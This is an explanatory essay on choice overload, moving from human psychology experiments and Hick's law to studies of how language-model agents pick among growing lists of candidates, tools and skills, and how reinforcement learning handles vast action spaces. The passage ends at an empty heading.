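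Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2011), in *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010), Choice overload*, answered that most of the experiments had tested whether larger sets do harm in general. They excluded people with expertise or clear preferences and all choices under time pressure, and found an average effect of 0.04 across the remaining 56 conditions. Also excluding their own experiments raised the average to 0.14 over 37 conditions, but the confidence interval still included zero. They noted that participants had no strong preferences in 58 of the original 63 conditions, so a lack of preferences cannot be enough to cause overload. They also warned that a hypothesis becomes untestable if its supporters add a new exception after every failure.

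The reply is convincing about preferences, but it doesn't rule out overload under a combination of conditions. Excluding choices made under time pressure also removed some of the cases where overload is most likely. An average effect of 0.14, with an interval that includes zero, is compatible with either a small effect or none.

### Four conditions that make overload likelier

*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) reports a second meta-analysis, of 99 observations with 7,202 participants. It focuses on moderators, conditions that change the size or direction of an effect, and identifies four that made a reliable difference.

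Choice set complexity concerns how the options' values compare. A choice is harder when many options are attractive, none is clearly the best, or each has a feature the others lack. Task difficulty concerns the structure of the decision, such as how many attributes describe each option, how the options are arranged, how much time there is, and whether people must justify their choice. Preference uncertainty is how unsure people are of what they want. The last moderator is the goal of the decision. Overload is more likely when people have to pick something and want to spend little effort on it than when they are only browsing.

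Extra information can make a large set of options manageable. Misuraca and colleagues report that people choosing among 24 mobile phones showed overload, compared with people choosing among 6, only when the researchers hid the brand names. This is probably because brand names let people rule out most of the phones without studying them.

Chernev and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of larger sets is significant once moderators are taken into account. This differs from the 2010 result partly because the two teams calculated different averages. An average that accounts for moderators applies to a particular mix of difficulty, complexity and uncertainty, and nobody knows whether the mix in these experiments resembles everyday choices. The selection of studies also matters, since 16 of the 29 sources in the 2010 analysis were unpublished manuscripts, which tended to report less overload.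 Both teams agree that larger sets are better for people who know what they want.

The evidence is weakest for the effect of the decision's goal. Zhang and Xu (2021) note in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens* that nearly all the experiments on that effect asked people whether they would rather choose from a small or a large assortment. Someone who prefers the small assortment might still choose better from the large one.

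### A best number of options that moves

Zhang and Xu propose that satisfaction rises and then falls as options are added. The peak should come at a larger number of options for people who know the products well, and at a smaller number for people under time pressure. A comparison of 6 options with 24 could then favor the larger set among experts and the smaller set among novices.

Zhang and Xu tested this idea by measuring how much experiments disagree. If the peak moves, results should vary most among experiments whose two set sizes lie on either side of it, because a shift in the peak can reverse which set does better. If circumstances only made the curve steeper or flatter, experiments near the peak should agree closely, since adding options there makes little difference. In the data from the 2015 meta-analysis, they found the most disagreement when the two set sizes averaged between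 10 and 12. They conclude that overload exists and that the best number of options varies.

This would explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues could not fit a single curve to all their data. But Zhang and Xu's test may not be reliable on noisy data. Their simulations added random errors of at most 10% of the average effect, whereas a real experiment with 80 people has a standard error of about 0.22, as large as many of the effects in question. A few small experiments with extreme results could produce a similar bulge in disagreement. Zhang and Xu also examined an online experiment in which 611 people chose from a page of between 12 and 72 chocolates. Average satisfaction was highest somewhere between 24 and 50, well above the 6 that seemed to suit the original chocolate tasters.

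People can also suffer from having too few options. According to *Overchoice and motivation* (2023), a page on the teaching site Wikiversity, Elena Reutskaja and colleagues (2022) found that feeling there are too few options predicts dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling there are too many. Such feelings are only a rough guide to the effect of the actual number of options, since a person may feel short of options when offered 50 unsuitable ones.

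### How much longer does it take to decide?

Most of these experiments measured satisfaction or willingness to choose, and speed is a separate matter. In 1952, the British psychologist William Hick measured how quickly people press the right key when one of several lamps lights up. The average reaction time, RT, followed a formula now called Hick's law:

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1).

Here n is the number of equally likely lamps, a is the time needed regardless of the number of lamps, and b is the time added whenever n + 1 doubles. The 1 accounts for the person's uncertainty about whether any lamp is about to light. Typically b is around 0.15 seconds, so going from 3 lamps to 7 adds about that much, as does going from 7 to 15.

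Each added step multiplies the number of possible sequences but only adds to the logarithm of that number. If Hick's law applied to sequences, the time to choose would therefore grow with the number of steps, not the number of possible sequences. For the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives about 42 minutes. No experiment supports stretching the law that far, but the calculation shows that a vast number of options need not slow a chooser much if the time it takes depends on the logarithm of that number.

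In some tasks, extra options slow people down even less than Hick's law predicts. When people feel a vibration under one fingertip and press with that finger, they respond about as quickly with eight possible fingers as with two. Long practice can also remove most of the difference in response time between two options and four. In both cases, people have little to work out between the signal and the response.

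Hick's law fails in the opposite direction when people have to read and judge each option, because the time then grows in proportion to the number of options. Scheibehenne and colleagues mention a Berlin guidebook with more than 1,200 restaurants. Reading it all at 30 seconds per entry would take ten hours, whereas Hick's law would predict less than two seconds on top of the fixed time a. Hardly anyone would do that, since a diner can first pick a district and then a cuisine. If each step rules out most of the remaining options, the time again grows roughly with the logarithm of their number. Speed therefore depends on how the options are arranged as well as how many there are.

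### Do people who look for the best get it?

In 2002, Barry Schwartz and colleagues introduced a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to maximize. People with high scores, whom psychologists call maximizers, tend to be less satisfied with what they choose. It is less clear whether they get better results.

The best-known evidence that people choose worse when they have more options comes from a 2006 study by Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz of students looking for their first job. Maximizers found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher than satisficers did, but were less satisfied with them and felt worse during the search. Students who aim for the best may also be more ambitious or care more about pay, so the study doesn't prove that longer searching raised their salaries. In a broader sample of adults, however, Andrew Parker, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and Baruch Fischhoff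 found in 2007 that maximizers reported more regret and more bad outcomes in their lives, such as avoidable money or legal trouble.

The two studies measured success differently, and the questionnaire mixes several traits. Some questions concern high standards, others the habit of looking for alternatives, and others difficulty deciding. A person could earn a high salary because of high standards and feel regret because of indecision. High standards are also compatible with satisficing, since an agent that follows Weitzman's rule sets a high aspiration level when searching takes little effort. The questionnaire therefore doesn't cleanly separate people who stop at a good-enough option from people who compare everything.

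Scheibehenne and colleagues' 2009 experiments did not show that large sets hurt maximizers more than other people, even though maximizers have the most comparing to do. The other studies in their meta-analysis that tested for this didn't show it either. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that many people avoid overload through simple shortcuts such as satisficing, and that experiments should record how people choose as well as what they choose. If they are right, the average effect may be weak partly because people who would have struggled to compare every option took shortcuts instead.

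### What could carry over to machines

Most of these experiments measured whether people made a choice or how they felt about it. Few measured whether people chose well, because there is no correct answer to which jam someone should buy. The essay experiment comes closer, but it measured how well the students wrote, and better essays don't prove that they chose better topics.

Even when there is a correct answer, people can choose it less often and still choose better on average. Suppose the options' values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A shopper who always finds the best of 6 options gets 0.86 on average. A shopper who can only narrow 24 options down to the top five, and then picks one of those at random, gets 0.88. The second shopper does slightly better despite finding the best option only one time in five, but may well regret passing up the others.

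Some causes of overload in people may not apply to machines. An AI system need not get tired, dread regret or worry about justifying its choice, although a system that learned from human writing might imitate such behavior. Only tests on language models can settle whether it does. Part of the human effect also seems to depend on how the options are presented. Misuraca and colleagues describe an experiment in which sorting a large set into groups relieved overload just as much when the groups had meaningless labels, such as A and B, as when the labels described the options. Meaningless labels do not help a program that scores each option separately.

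Findings about people failing to choose are also hard to apply to programs. A shopper who leaves without jam may have given up, or may have sensibly expected to find something better elsewhere. Most programs have to return an answer, so difficulty choosing would make them run longer or choose worse.

Comparing more options does take more work for machines as well as people. An early measure of information load multiplied the number of options by the number of attributes describing each one. In the pencil experiment, six attributes per pencil make 36 facts for 6 pencils and 180 for 30, while 30 pencils with one attribute each make only 30. A machine must also process those facts if it examines every option, and limited computing power restricts it much as time pressure restricts a shopper. Clear preferences and familiar brands help people by reducing the number of options they have to compare,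 and a good proposal distribution does the same for a machine.

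## Do AI agents choose worse when they have more options?

Language models usually pick the right option less often when the list is longer. Accuracy drops most when the options are similar, and stronger models usually lose accuracy more slowly. A good shortlist restores much of the lost accuracy, but a poor one can be worse than the full list because it leaves out the right option.

### One right answer among 640

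Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a numbered list of candidates, exactly one of which was correct. The tasks included diagnosing hospital patients, finding the passage needed to answer a question, sorting scientific papers into categories and answering exam questions. Most lists had 5 to 160 candidates, but the diagnosis lists went up to 640.

Accuracy fell on every task, though by very different amounts.

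| Task | Model | 5 candidates | 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 77.5% |
| Diagnosis | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0% | 9.0% |
| Finding a passage | Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Finding a passage | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 95.3% | 62.2% |
| Finding a passage | Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% |

GPT-5.4 was right 68.0% of the time with 320 possible diagnoses and 49.0% of the time with 640. The other three models scored between 0% and 9% with 640. Lin and colleagues also had two smaller models reason step by step, criticize their own first answers, study worked examples or compare candidates two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the lists grew.

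Longer lists also make longer prompts, and language models often do worse on long prompts. To separate the effect of length from the effect of more options, the researchers kept the list the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. Accuracy at finding passages never fell by more than half a percentage point, and for Phi-4-mini it rose by up to 7 points. Accuracy at diagnosis fell by at most 8.5 points. The added text was one short neutral passage repeated many times, which is probably easier to ignore than a plausible diagnosis. In a more convincing test, the researchers made the wrong diagnoses wordier, which lengthened the average prompt for 160 candidates from about 13,000 tokens to 20,000. Unlike adding candidates, this did not consistently lower accuracy.

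### What goes wrong in a long comparison

Lin and colleagues found two failure patterns in the open models, whose internal scores they could read. In the first, the model becomes less sure of the correct answer. A candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers with that candidate's number, and the margin is the correct candidate's score minus the highest score of any wrong candidate. On the passage task, the average margin was positive for all three open models with 5 candidates, but negative for Llama and Phi with 160, so on average these two models favored a wrong answer. Most of the change came from a fall in the correct candidate's score, though the strongest wrong candidate also gained when the researchers looked at probabilities instead of logarithms.

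In the second pattern, the model picks candidates near the top of the list too often. With 160 diagnoses, Llama picked from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. This capped its accuracy at about 39%. The preference remained when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so the cause is the candidates' position, not their numbers. The researchers also kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved the correct one down the list. The later it appeared, the more often the model stuck with the wrong candidate it had preferred before the correct one was added.

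Two simple remedies address these patterns. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick a winner from each, and repeats this with the winners until one candidate is left. The other shuffles the list several times, has the model pick from each version, and then has it choose among those picks. Lin and colleagues report that, with 160 candidates, both remedies raised Llama's accuracy by roughly 20 points on diagnosis and on passages. Their figures for passages are below.

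| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Small groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled orders | 76.5% | about 6 | 8.7 |

The figure for shuffling is in doubt. When the researchers repeated that method with five random seeds, apparently in the same setting, they got 54.4%, which is lower than a single pass. They don't explain why the two results differ. With grouping, a correct candidate that loses in an early round cannot come back. Groups of 10 or 20 did better than smaller ones, but accuracy still declined as lists grew. The researchers tried both remedies only on open models, so nobody knows how much they would help GPT-5.4.

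### Does lower accuracy mean a worse choice?

A random guess is right 20% of the time with 5 candidates and 0.16% of the time with 640. GPT-5.4 therefore did about five times as well as chance on the short list and about 310 times as well on the long one. It was wrong more often on the long list, but it also ruled out far more candidates.

Accuracy would fall even if a model compared each pair of candidates equally well in short and long lists. Suppose that every wrong candidate has the same small, independent chance of being chosen over the right one. GPT-5.4's 98.5% accuracy with four wrong candidates would imply a chance of about 0.4% for each. At that rate, its accuracy would be 55% with 159 wrong candidates and 9% with 639, but it was actually 77.5% and 49.0%. The calculation is rough, because mistakes cluster on hard questions and so add up more slowly than independent ones, but it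 shows that falling accuracy alone doesn't prove that long lists impair comparison. The tests that changed only the correct candidate's position are better evidence, since a model whose comparisons were unimpaired would do equally well wherever that candidate appeared.

The experiment also put the correct answer on every list, however short. An agent that picked 5 of the 640 diagnoses at random would include the right one only 0.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 would do better with a list of 5 only if that list contained the right diagnosis at least half the time, since 98.5% of one half is about 49%. Whether to shorten the list therefore depends on how often the shortening method keeps the right diagnosis.

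The tasks had a single right answer and counted all wrong answers equally, so they cannot show whether a model that missed the best option chose one nearly as good.

### Shopping with 100 search results

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured how much customers gained or lost from their agents' choices. They built a simulated market in which language-model agents shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. A customer might want flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. A meal that meets every requirement is worth about twice the average price to the customer, and any other meal is worth nothing. Welfare is the total value customers receive minus what they pay.

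In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, the researchers varied how many search results each agent received. Welfare was lower with 100 results than with 3 for each of these models:

| Model | Loss of welfare with 100 results instead of 3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.4% |

These percentages may overstate how much the choices worsened. At average prices, a customer gains about the price of a meal by buying a suitable one and loses the same amount by buying an unsuitable one, so welfare would halve if the share of suitable purchases fell from 90% to 70%. The result for GPT-5 is also weak evidence of how it would shop if it reasoned for longer.

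Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not get better results. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from weaknesses in the agents combined with the design of this market, and that it may not be inherent to such markets. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to keep track of and is more likely to receive a poor offer early.

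Early offers matter because agents across models accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing. Taking the first offer saves time and loses nothing when the offers are equally good. But a satisficer checks each offer against a standard, and an agent that pays for a meal without the required outdoor seating has either skipped the check or done it badly. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the three best-matching businesses, welfare came close to the best possible, so these agents could choose well from a good short list that someone else had made.

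### Tools and skills that resemble each other

AI agents may have skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on libraries of up to 200 artificial skills. Both models chose the right skill more than 90% of the time when choosing among 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time among 200. The fitted curve is more gradual than a phase transition such as water freezing, to which Li compares the decline. It puts GPT-4o-mini at about 72% for 50 skills and 45% for 100.

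Similarity between skills explains part of the decline. Both models scored 100% with 20 skills that did clearly different things, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points when Li used ten pairs of similar skills, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. Li didn't test more than 20 clearly different skills, so the number of skills may also matter in larger libraries. The length of each skill's instructions made no clear difference.

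Some of the errors may have been harmless, because Li measured whether the model chose the intended skill, not whether it could finish the task with the one it chose. The 200 skills consisted of 40 categories with five versions each, and only one version counted as correct. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among the five would score 20%, about what both models scored. In another experiment, the wrong choices included "Compute Total" when the right one was "Calculate Sum".

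In that experiment, Li also had the models choose a category first and then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to 84% and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) found that performance dropped at moderate library sizes in several other studies where the model searched one flat list.

Agents can also fail by choosing nothing. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, each including the one the task required. Most of the decline in performance came between 1 and 10 skills. With the larger libraries, most failures came from using no skill rather than picking a wrong one. These agents resemble shoppers who leave without buying jam, except that an agent can still attempt the task without a skill.

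Bigger libraries can improve results when the new skills cover new tasks. In *WebXSkill* (2026), agents that operate websites completed 62.8% of tasks with a library of 105 skills and 69.5% with 591. They reached 69.5% by first narrowing the library to skills suited to the current web page. When they searched all 591 skills instead, they completed only 59.1%. The best size also differs between models. *CaSKG* (2026) tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills and got the best results with 500 for one model and 1,000 for another, much as the best number of options seems to vary among people.

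### A shortlist must contain the right tool

Many systems use a separate search program to draw up a shortlist of tools for the model to choose from. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, compared this with showing the model every tool. On a public set of tools, a model that saw the full list chose correctly 92.4% of the time with 15 tools and 78.2% with 640, which was worse than every shortlist method they tried. Alibaba Cloud's own catalog of 3,616 tools was too long for the model to read at once. With a shortlist of 15, the model chose correctly 81.6% of the time. The shortlist contained the right tool 98.2% of the time, so most of the errors came from the model's choice among the 15.

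A shortlist of tools chosen by the wrong criterion can be worse than no shortlist. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested four models on 102 office tasks with 100 tools, varying which tools the models were shown at each step.

| Tools the model could see | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten that best matched the request's wording | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
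| Five that best matched the request's wording | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| All that could run at that step | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| Only the next one needed | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

The filters based on wording sometimes left out a necessary tool or kept one that sounded relevant but wasn't useful yet. The best filter worked out the shortest sequence of tools from the current situation to the goal and showed the model only the next tool, so the model had nothing left to choose. The filter's success therefore shows that a program can make the choice when researchers have specified in advance exactly what every tool needs and produces, but not that models choose better from short lists.

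The four models also differed greatly. With all 100 tools visible, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them. Any fixed limit on how many tools an agent can handle will therefore go out of date quickly. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both companies had stronger models by late 2026.

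A shorter list of tools makes an agent's choice easier but is more likely to omit the right one. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 120 requests and a registry of 370 tools.

| Length of shortlist | Right tool on the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
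| Adjusted to each request, 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The lists of five gave the best overall result, even though the model chose less accurately from them than from shorter lists. Some of the shorter lists' apparent advantage probably comes from easier requests, because a short list is more likely to include the right tool when the request is easy.

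A long shortlist can look better than it is because it may include a suitable tool by luck. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) discusses an agent with 58 tools, of which perhaps four suit a given task. A random selection of 20 would contain at least one of the four about 83% of the time. As the number of options shown to a model rises from 10 to 100, the chance that the list includes a correct option approaches 100%, but the model's accuracy falls by 10 to 16 points.

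Drawing up the shortlist also gets harder as the library grows. In *SkillZip* (2026), the top result of one existing search method was correct 72.1% of the time with 200 skills and 41.8% with 100,000. The method increasingly returned skills that were on the right topic but did the wrong thing. *SkillGATE* (2026) compared search methods as a library grew from 1,000 skills to about 26,000. A method that worked down a tree of categories lost 38 points, because choosing the wrong category early on excluded the right skill. A method that ranked all the skills by similarity to the request lost only 10. Categories therefore help only when the search method can identify the right one or go back after a mistake.

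### What longer menus do to speed

Models take longer to choose when they have to read about more tools. In the tests by Li and colleagues on Alibaba Cloud, choosing a tool took an average of 6.2 seconds with 15 tools, 14.4 seconds with 60 and 55.7 seconds with 372. The number of tokens rose from about 21,000 with 15 tools to 506,000 with 372.

Extra options can slow an agent without making its choices worse. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent that received descriptions of all its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. The agent completed nine of ten tasks with both 42 and 200 tools, but its average time per task rose from 9.8 to 22.1 seconds. With 2,000 tools, the descriptions no longer fit into the model's prompt, and the agent completed no tasks. An agent that called its tools by writing code slowed much less. It completed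 all ten tasks with 42 tools, taking 3.6 seconds per task, and nine with 2,000 tools, taking 6.3 seconds. A difference of one task means little in a test of ten, but the differences in time are large.

In the same study, an agent did worse when nothing limited its search after a shortlist failed. With 2,000 tools, the shortlist contained less than half of the tools the tasks needed. When the agent could keep searching without limit, it averaged 223 seconds per task and completed four of the ten tasks. With a cap on the extra searching, it averaged 16 seconds and completed nine.

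Shorter descriptions can help as much as fewer options. In *SkillAlign* (2026), agents performing simulated household tasks succeeded 47.9% of the time when they saw the full text of 1,000 skills and 72.1% when they saw compressed versions. For small libraries, filtering may be unnecessary. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) found that with a library of 200 skills, showing OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex all of them worked slightly better than showing it a shortlist. But as the library grew from 500 to 2,000 skills, showing everything increased token use from 1.9 million to 5.8 million, while a shortlist kept it below 1.4 million.

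Agents can also lose time by thinking too long before they act. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) describes models that keep reasoning about what an action might do when they could try it and find out. An agent fixing a program, for example, may keep theorizing about why a test fails without running it. More computing power doesn't solve this, because if the agent has misunderstood the situation, longer reasoning compounds the error. The study concerns deliberation in general, so it doesn't show that having more options makes agents overthink.

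## How can a system learn when it has too many actions to try?

A system can learn to choose among far more actions than it could try if each attempt teaches it about similar actions, or if it starts with a good idea of which actions are promising. Without either advantage, it may learn nothing. In experiments from 2026, language models that gave an answer almost no probability before training never learned it from pass-or-fail rewards.

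### Why plain Q-learning breaks down

Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. This value is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each attempt, the system corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

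Here r is the reward the system has just received, and s′ is the situation it has reached. The step size α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. To act, the system takes the action with the highest Q.

A vast action space makes it hard both to estimate the value of each action and to find the action with the highest estimate. If the system keeps its estimates in a table, it has no information about an action until it tries it. A million actions in each of 1,000 situations make a billion entries, and if rewards are noisy, each entry needs several attempts. A system that settles for an adequate action can stop before it has tried everything, but it still has to find one.

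A neural network can estimate the values of many untried actions, because it gives similar values to similar actions, but it doesn't make the action with the highest value easier to find. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, point out that a network that takes a situation and an action as input has to run once per action. Choosing among a million actions therefore takes a million runs. A network can instead produce all the values in one run, much as a language model scores its whole vocabulary, but its last layer then needs one output per action. That is practical for 100,000 tokens but not for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. Whichever way the system searches, it tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated.

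### Learning from similar actions

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided most of these evaluations with a design they named Wolpertinger, which gives each action a position in a space where similar actions lie close together. One network, the actor, takes the situation as input and outputs a point in that space. The point usually doesn't match any real action, so a search finds the k real actions nearest to it. With an approximate index, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of those k actions, and the system takes the one with the highest estimate.

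The critic is there because a bad action can lie among good ones. Suppose each neighbor has a probability f of being broken, which puts its value c below the local average, while the values of the others are spread evenly within b of that average. The best of k neighbors then falls short of the highest possible value by an average of

fᵏ(c − b) + (2b/(k + 1)) × (1 − fᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − f).

For b = 1, c = 5 and half the neighbors broken, the shortfall is 3.5 with one neighbor, 0.37 with ten and 0.04 with 100. Most of the benefit comes from the first few neighbors. The total number of actions doesn't appear in the formula.

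In one test, the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with puddles by choosing 20-step plans. Each step went either down or right, which gave 2²⁰ (about a million) plans. Using the plan nearest to the actor's point made training up to 1,250 times as fast as scoring every plan, and the agent found a nearly optimal route. It also learned better with long plans than when it chose between two actions at each step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think this is because the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and many squares looked alike. The much larger action space made learning easier here because the agent could commit to a route with fewer decisions.

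The results were weaker on a simulated recommendation system with 13,138 items, where some items were useful only in particular situations. An agent that took the nearest item without scoring any others failed to learn. Scoring the nearest 5% or 10% of items worked about as well as scoring all of them, but the agent needed a list of likely good items to guide its exploration. When it explored at random in the larger versions of the task, it typically reached only half the performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' method made choosing an action faster, but they concluded that exploration remains a problem for an agent that starts from scratch.

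Wolpertinger also has to store the position of every action. In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) found that it ran out of memory with ten billion actions. Their method, Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning, does not store these positions. It treats an action as a row of N whole numbers, such as the number of units a warehouse should order of each of N products. The actor outputs N numbers, which may be fractions. The system then generates a few dozen nearby actions by shifting each number independently by at most a fixed distance L, with small shifts more likely than large ones. The critic picks the best of these actions.

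To train the actor, the system makes 40 random variations of the actor's output and scores them with the critic. It then moves the actor toward an average of the variations that gives far more weight to those with high scores. Aiming for the single highest-scoring variation would be riskier, because the critic may have overestimated it.

The method handled problems with up to 10³⁶ actions. In mazes where the numbering of the options had no useful order, it did up to 66% better than an earlier method that varied one number at a time. In a separate timing test, choosing an action took 3.3 milliseconds with 3,125 actions and 3.2 milliseconds with 50⁵⁰ (about 10⁸⁵). Learning slowed modestly, as the large mazes and recommendation tasks needed two to four times as many rounds of practice as the small ones.

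The search is easier than it sounds because the actor has only 20 numbers to adjust, even though they can be combined in an astronomical number of ways. Hoppe and colleagues suggest testing about L × N candidates, which is 40 for 20 numbers and a distance of 2, although that neighborhood contains 5²⁰ actions, about 95 trillion. So few candidates are enough only if improving some of the numbers brings the system closer to a good action. The guarantee of local improvement therefore assumes that nearby actions have similar values. The method also beat its rivals at recommending films, where neighboring numbers may not represent similar films, but no guarantee covers that case. A trained system fails if someone renumbers the options. And if only one combination of the 20 numbers earned any reward, the critic would have no trend to learn from.

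Another approach shortens the list of actions before learning begins. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) uses the example of a pharmacy that cannot stock every medicine. The algorithm draws a patient at random, finds the best drug for that patient, adds it to the stock, and repeats K times. Suppose a group of similar drugs contains the best choice for a fraction q of patients. The chance that no drug from that group ends up in stock is (1 − q)ᴷ. With 1,000 sampled patients and a group that suits 1% of them, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. The algorithm may well miss drugs that suit almost nobody, but this does little harm on average.

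Covering all possible drugs evenly would take far more. If ten properties describe a drug and the pharmacy wants one drug for every combination of values in steps of 0.1, it needs about ten billion drugs. With the shorter list, the agent has less to learn, but whenever the best action isn't on the list, it loses a little value in every round, however long it practices.

Zhou and Mannor assume that similar actions have similar effects and that future patients resemble the sampled ones. They also assume that someone can find a nearly optimal action for each sampled patient, which means solving the full problem many times in advance. That can be worthwhile for a company that makes thousands of similar decisions, but it doesn't help a system facing its first hard problem.

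### Searching only the moves a policy suggests

Game-playing programs can limit their search by learning which moves deserve attention. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program, and still won their match. AlphaZero ran a large neural network for each position, so the difference in computing power was not as large as the difference in positions examined.

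AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it next examines the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of the continuations the search has examined after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move, and c is a constant. After 100 visits, with c = 1, an untried move gets a bonus of 4 if the policy gives it 40%, but only 0.01 if the policy gives it 0.1%. The search therefore doesn't try the unlikely move unless the likelier moves turn out badly or it runs for much longer. Afterwards, AlphaZero trains its policy to imitate the moves the search favored, so the next search starts from better proposals.

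MuZero, a later program, learned to predict how its environment responds instead of being given the rules. But its search still depended on being able to list every action, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. Their program, Sampled MuZero, draws a small set of actions from its policy and plans using only those. It can therefore handle continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, where there are infinitely many options. They tested it on Go and on two collections of control tasks.

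Sampling makes the search depend heavily on the policy. If the program draws 20 actions independently, it has a 64% chance of including an action to which the policy gives a 5% probability, but only a 2% chance of including one with a 0.1% probability. Over thousands of games it will still try the rarer action many times and can learn how good it is, but it will probably never try an action with a probability of one in a trillion.

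AlphaZero could start from random play because it played against a copy of itself. Even a player that moves at random wins some of those games, so it always had something to learn from. A system that submits random text as a mathematical proof never gets a first success.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, the AI researcher Shunyu Yao imagines two boxes, one empty and one containing $1 million. Choosing at random earns $500,000 on average. With infinitely many empty boxes added, the average falls to zero. Yao uses the boxes to explain a puzzle about language models. Letting a model reason before it acts adds an unlimited number of possible thoughts to its action space. None of these thoughts changes the outside world, so they look like empty boxes, yet models that reason make better decisions.

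Yao answers that pretraining has already shown the model many such thoughts in many situations, and that choosing the right ones helps it find the money. He presents this as an intuition, without a full explanation. The experiments in his *Research Statement* are stronger evidence. GPT-4 solved 7% of puzzles in the Game of 24, an arithmetic game, when it followed a single line of reasoning. It solved 74% with a method that generated several possible thoughts at each step, had the model judge them, and pursued the promising ones. Enlarging the space of thoughts helped because GPT-4 could propose sensible ones and distinguish good ones from bad ones.

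Having infinitely many boxes is a problem only if the chooser is equally likely to pick each one. If it has a 1% chance of picking the box with the money, it earns $10,000 on average, however many empty boxes there are.

Prior knowledge can improve the odds enormously even when it is imprecise. Suppose a task takes 12 decisions with ten options each, and only one of the 10¹² combinations works. An agent choosing at random has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. If a pretrained model gives the right option a probability of 68% at each decision, the chance rises to 0.68¹², or about 1%.

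| | Blind agent | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the right option at each decision | 10% | 68% |
| Hit rate for the whole task | one in a trillion | one in 100 |
| Average time to first success, at one attempt per second | about 32,000 years | under two minutes |
| Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | 6 in 100 billion | 47% |

The last row matters most for learning, because a system trained on pass-or-fail rewards needs an occasional success to reinforce.

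### Is prior knowledge necessary?

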